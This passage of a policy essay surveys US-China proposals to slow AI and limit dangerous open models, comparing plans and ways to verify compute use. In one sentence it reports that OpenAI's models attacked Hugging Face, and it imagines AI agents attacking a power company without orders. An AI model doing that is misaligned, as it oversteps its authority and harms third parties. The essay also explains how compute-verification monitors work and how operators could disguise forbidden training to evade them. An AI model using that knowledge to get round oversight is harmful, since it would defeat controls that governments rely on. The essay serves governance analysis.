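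The same suspicion greeted the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei published his essay saying the leading laboratories must slow down. Within nine hours the four biggest had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

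Both governments dismissed the idea at first. On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (Forlini, 2026, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. In China the proposal also looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

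In *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused the companies of trying to protect their market dominance. It noted that they were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public. The accusation has some force, since a rule that slows everyone helps whoever is ahead. But Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI had said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, and companies have easier ways to win customers than warning them that a product could be deadly.

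Looking at what a proposal requires is more useful than guessing at motives. Baruch wanted Soviet secrets at the start and offered American disarmament at the end, so Moscow had good reason to doubt him whatever he intended. A proposal from an American company is easier to believe if it requires that company to give something up early, and if the limits don't just preserve the current ranking.

The September reactions fit Sears's theory, because each government treated a warning about everyone's survival as a question about its rival. They are less relevant to the weak version. A general slowdown requires both countries to slow all AI development, and its supporters were mainly worried about losing control of AI. Keeping a few dangerous capabilities away from criminals requires both countries to give up much less and doesn't affect most of the competition.

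### What rivalry pays for, and what other countries want

National rivalry also leads governments to fund protection. In 1951, during the Korean War, American fear of a biological attack helped create the Epidemic Intelligence Service, whose disease investigators went on to fight ordinary outbreaks around the world. Legislators who would never vote for spending to protect humanity as a whole may vote for more secure power stations if they think China could attack the existing ones. If a government stopped talking about China, its budget for such improvements might shrink.

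This is a good argument against relying on appeals to humanity alone. But rivalry leads governments to fund attack as well as defense, and an agency that finds a software flaw may keep it secret for its own use instead of getting it fixed. The weak version doesn't require governments to stop competing. They can justify spending on software repairs or disease monitoring as national defense, and other countries will benefit from much of it.

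People in other countries may object that nobody consulted them. A clinic that runs a free Chinese model on its own computer could lose more from a ban on strong open models than it would gain in safety. Many governments also remember the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five kept theirs and promised to work toward disarmament. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. If Washington and Beijing kept the best AI for themselves in humanity's name, other governments would have a similar complaint, and some might let companies release strong open models from their territory.

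The strong version doesn't resolve this objection by itself, because it requires counting what foreigners lose from restrictions as well as the lives that restrictions save. Those losses include treatments that doctors never find because they lack a good model. This favors restricting only the narrow abilities that could cause mass harm and leaving the rest of a model open. Countries that accept the limits would also have more reason to keep them if they got help with their own defenses and a say in setting the limits.

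## Agreements that would reach beyond two governments

If Washington and Beijing agreed to bar American and Chinese companies from publishing any model able to help an amateur make a pathogen, the agreement would cover most of the strong open-weight models. It would not apply to the French company Mistral, and it would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people around the world have already downloaded.

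An agreement to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities has to address each point at which they can spread. A new capability first exists inside a laboratory, so someone has to test models there, or limit how fast they improve, before it can spread. Nobody can recall a published model, so countries need a common rule on which weights a company may publish. A company elsewhere could develop the same capability, so the rule has to cover other states. Governments that distrust one another will want ways to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Countries also have to defend themselves against the models already in circulation. Most of the countries whose help is needed have no frontier models, so they need a reason to join.

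### What the main proposals would do

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely. Amodei still wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

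*A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion*, a work in progress from the research organization Forethought, proposes a plan for the period when AI might begin to speed up all technological progress enormously. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for one month once a panel of experts decided that this period had begun. It would use the month to hold a convention and draft treaties on AI, new weapons and other matters. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, although the United States would probably still make the decisions.

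The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but doesn't expect events to follow it. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of *AI 2040*, explains how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both can audit.

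| | Amodei | Forethought | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | Evaluators inside companies, legal limits on speed | A one-month American pause, then treaties | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Publishing weights | Tests for open and closed models alike | For the convention to decide | Research public, frontier weights private |
| Verification | Evaluators with employee-like access | Other countries have to show that they have paused | Joint control of chips, audited data centers |
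| Other countries | Democracies first, then authoritarian states if possible | Delegates from countries that pause | Observers, who get data centers, access to models and a share of the wealth |

Alvin Graylin's proposals for the Asia Society are more modest. He favors safety channels between the two governments and narrower export controls. These would be the easiest to adopt, but a channel for warnings can't stop a company from publishing a model.

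The proposals differ most in what happens to the American lead. Amodei wants to slow down without losing it. In Plan A, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and Alexander thinks China would agree partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty's limits on training. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* instead recommends extending the lead to gain leverage in negotiations. That could work if Beijing expects to fall further behind, but probably not if it expects to catch up soon, as Stalin did in 1946.

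### Tests inside the laboratories

Testing has advanced further than the other requirements. British and American institutes already test models together, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Reuters reported that the six companies that signed the White House accord have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

Evaluators inside a company can see a capability while the model is still in training. That matters for dispersal because a thief could take the weights at that stage, months before any test of a finished product. But evaluators need someone to act on what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but American supervisors noticed serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and didn't make it fix them before it collapsed in March 2023.

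In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race. A law would answer part of this objection, provided the government, not the company, chooses the evaluators and decides what happens when they find a problem.

Testing also needs to work across borders. China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States helped set up in 2024. Even America's allies may have trouble getting access to American models. The Trump administration has not published its framework for testing models before release, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework forbids companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its chance to test them early.

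### A common rule for publishing weights

No international rule determines which weights a company may publish. China's draft export controls might require a license for a model that is good at hacking, and the US government has shown that it can stop a closed model. But the two governments have not agreed on a common standard.

A standard would have to set a level of danger and a way to measure it. A rule that allowed any model only slightly more dangerous than those already public would let each release raise the baseline for the next. If each new model were 10% more capable than the last, public models would be 2.6 times as capable after ten releases (1.1^10). A fixed level avoids this, although negotiators would have to agree on it in advance, and defenses might improve enough to justify raising it.

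A publishing rule would be much easier to verify than a limit on training, because any breach would be public. If a Chinese company published a forbidden model, American testers could download it the same day, so neither country would have to let inspectors into its data centers. A government could still break the rule by arranging a leak. It could also keep the same model for its army, but the rule would be meant to keep the capability from criminals.

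Plan A's version partly conflicts with the argument from spread. It keeps frontier weights private because anyone could remove the safeguards from a published model, but it makes AI research public so that each country can see what the others are doing. Public methods let any company with enough chips build its own frontier model. In comments on the plan's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that governments should restrict the sharing of research, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons. Another asked what would happen if, under such restrictions, both governments secretly learned of a very efficient method, since each could use it without the other knowing. Someone who helped write the plan also worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

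Openness therefore suits an agreement if the main problem is distrust between two states, but secrecy is better if the main aim is to keep capabilities from everyone else. A compromise would let inspectors from both countries see the research without publishing all of it, but the two governments would still share a dangerous secret.

### How to check chips and data centers

If an agreement limits training, each party has to know how the others are using their chips, and the first step is to count the chips. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and their records show who bought them. Most chips sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. Alexander reports that the Plan A team thinks investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way.

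The next step is to check the work itself. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two approaches. Inspectors could allow only inference (running a finished model to answer requests) on approved models, which amounts to a ban on new training. Or they could allow training within limits and check that each run complies. The second approach is technically harder but lets progress continue. Plan A would start with inference only and move to verified training later. Lui doesn't object to work on the first approach but warns against relying on it almost entirely.

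One method is to rerun a random sample of the work. The operator keeps a tamper-proof record of every job's input, model and answer, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs to see whether the answers match. This is more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If inspectors rerun one job in 1,000 and the operator has disguised 5,000 pieces of forbidden training as ordinary requests, they have a 99.3% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^5000). If the operator has disguised only 100, the chance is about 10%.

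Another method uses cryptographic proofs to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data in it. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by Anthropic and outside researchers, describes a system called FlashProve, in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. Anthropic says such proofs could help check compliance with rules on pacing. They don't rule out cheating by themselves, because a proof about one answer doesn't show what other chips are doing.

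Inspectors therefore also need to account for work that the operator never recorded. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to do this from outside the chip, measuring the electric current feeding it with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable. Software learned the patterns of the permitted work, idling and inference, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise it. When training alternated with declared inference, the software caught all 188 episodes, typically after three seconds.

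The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and inspectors could look for many chips raising alarms together, since large training runs use thousands at once. A more serious weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model while the software is learning what permitted work looks like. The software might then treat training as normal and fail to flag it later. Inspectors would have to supervise this learning period themselves.

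These tools are still at the research stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways to gather evidence about AI systems without full access to them. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a LessWrong writer who signs as David (in Somerville) and says he isn't an expert concludes that none of the tools is ready to deploy. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centers down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let owners turn the data centers back on, which would make a treaty much cheaper.

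Even perfect verification tools would not remove the need for trust. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that each side must still believe the other's first declaration of its chips and trust the inspectors not to spy. Monitoring can also reveal a violation without giving either country a reason to stay in the deal when its leaders or its relative power change. Plan A tries to deter both countries from leaving by having each build its new data centers where the other could easily seize them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Each country would also destroy its own chips if the deal collapsed. Congress seems unlikely to fund this arrangement.

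*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different complaint, that Plan A's deal is mostly a way to see what others are doing. Two presidents would then have to bargain over what to ban, case by case. Early arms control treaties set numerical limits in advance partly to avoid such bargaining, but nobody knows which limits would still make sense for AI in five years.

### Why the checks get weaker

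The missing 1.5% of chips could still be dangerous. If China had a million high-end chips, 15,000 would stay hidden. At about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they could do 10^26 operations in a little over six months. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than that to train. A hidden project could therefore build a model of that class if it had Anthropic's methods and data, though that is a large condition. It could also skip training and use the chips to run about 750 copies of Kimi K3.

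According to Alexander, the Plan A team estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. That is much harder than training a model as good as this year's, so the two figures don't conflict. But the team published its estimate five months before Anthropic's disclosure, which is a reason to think the hidden chips could do more than the team assumed.

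Better algorithms make the problem worse each year. A university with 150 such chips has a hundredth of the hidden project's computing power. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the university could do the same work in the same time after about four years, or after two if it falls tenfold a year. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of smaller sites, and the records that help them find a giant data center would be less useful for finding a room full of chips. Alexander accepts that once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no deal can work between parties that don't trust each other.

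Plan A deals with this partly by trying to slow research on algorithms and partly by aiming to finish its work within a couple of decades. One supporter of the plan in the LessWrong discussion guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so limits on training would slow that progress too. If that is right, verification could stay useful for much longer, though it will still become less useful over time. Any agreement based on counting chips should therefore include a plan for when counting them is no longer useful.

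### Defending against models already in circulation

Limits on new models do not affect an attacker who already has GLM-5.3. So far, defense has consisted of separate efforts, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the warnings that British and European cyber agencies issued about the PHP flaws. Countries have no common fund for the volunteers who maintain software used in every country, and few small organizations get early access to the best models for defense.

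Sharing information about flaws is harder than sharing repairs, because a government that told the other about every unrepaired flaw would give it the means to attack. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence uses the reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret.

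A safer arrangement would be to share finished security patches and release them everywhere on the same day. This would help even if the two governments remained hostile, since hospitals in Chengdu and Cleveland often run the same software. It could still fail where nobody installs the patches, so poorer countries would need money and staff to install them quickly.

Biological defenses have a similar gap. Many companies that make DNA to order screen their customers voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover American and Chinese companies, but a screening rule would close the gap only if it included every country with such a company.

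### What other countries have to offer, and what they would want

Some countries without frontier models have a good deal of power over an agreement. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Alexander describes the chip companies outside America and China as being in client states on very short leashes. The Netherlands has followed much of American policy on chip exports, but it would have to pass and enforce its own rules. Taiwan's part in a deal would be delicate because Beijing claims the island. Chinese companies such as Moonshot also rent computing power abroad, so inspectors would need access to data centers in other countries.

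A country that lacks any of these can still undermine an agreement by letting a company publish a forbidden model from its territory. Suppose ten countries outside the agreement each have a 5% chance of this happening in a given year. The chance that it happens in at least one of them is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If eight of them join and comply, the chance falls to about 10%.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and its terms show how a treaty can attract nearly every country. Forethought cites it among the treaties that have worked better than the United Nations. Members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was costly. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, a fund to pay for the change.

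Something similar might work for AI while the members control most advanced chips. They could limit chip sales and access to the best closed models to countries that keep the publishing rule, and pay for better defenses at hospitals and power companies in poorer countries. The comparison has limits, since companies soon developed good substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and a clinic that relies on a free model would want an equally cheap one in return for supporting a ban. The offer also gets weaker as countries need fewer chips to train a dangerous model.

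Governments would also want influence. Plan A offers them wealth and data centers but little say in decisions, which would likely remind India and others of the nuclear treaty they called discriminatory. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favors a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would build AGI together. This would give members a real share of control but leave out China. Amodei's approach also leaves out China. The Decoder described his June essay as Cold War logic because he treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies with its own supply chains. Such an alliance could quickly bring in Mistral and ASML, but not Chinese companies such as Moonshot.

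*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian research center CIGI, aims to include everyone. It would commit states to sharing AI's benefits, dealing with global risks and making decisions that the world accepts as legitimate. In a framework convention, states usually agree on general aims first and add detailed rules later. The Montreal Protocol came two years after its framework convention, but an AI convention could take much longer to produce any rule about model weights.

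Existing global bodies are mainly forums for discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on governing AI, both limited to non-military matters. Neither can inspect a laboratory or stop the release of a model. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It could give developing countries a larger voice, but Washington is unlikely to accept rules from a body that China leads.

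The Security Council could act faster. In 2004 it ordered every state to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors. If the United States and China agreed on a similar order about publishing the most dangerous models, it would pass as long as Britain, France and Russia did not veto it and enough other council members voted for it. But many countries have been slow to carry out the 2004 order, and some would resent a new one they had no part in writing.

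### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Before the two presidents met in Washington in late September 2026, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. But the meeting produced a new channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Axios described the channel as a way to report AI incidents, alongside a regular dialogue.

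Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company without orders, much as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and share what it knew about stopping it. The channel will work only if both sides use it when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

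Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not explain what these were. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which might eventually specify some of the guardrails.

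The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. If Bessent is right, the promise goes well beyond Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would be very hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that is fairly optimistic about verifying other agreements, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons.

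Trump and Xi disagree about who else should take part in an agreement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Both positions leave room for a bilateral deal but offer little to other countries.

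Chips remain the main dispute. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disagreements left unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the truce. Amodei wants talks and export controls at the same time, which is possible because countries often negotiate with rivals they are trying to hold back. But Plan A's joint control of chips would be much harder to set up while one side was using chips against the other.

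### What two governments could do first

Washington and Beijing could begin testing frontier models almost immediately, because nearly all the companies that build them are American or Chinese. Each government could test its own companies' models by a common method, without showing the other the weights. The United States could also begin alone. *America First* raises the possibility that it could control the pace of AI development by itself, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. The case for doing so is strongest if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American ones.

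The publishing rule should come next, starting with biological weapons, where the two governments' interests are most similar. A rule on hacking models would take longer to negotiate, and a limit on training would take longer still, since neither side has the tools to check compliance easily.

A useful first agreement could therefore be small. Each government would test how much its companies' models help with pathogens, forbid publication of models above a fixed level, and use the incident channel to report a theft or leak. The governments could do this without jointly controlling chips or agreeing on who is ahead.

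The United States and China could not keep an agreement working alone for long, because companies in many more countries will be able to build models with dangerous capabilities as the compute required falls. Washington and Beijing would have to bring those countries in before then, while access to chips is still valuable, starting with France and the countries that make chips or host large data centers.
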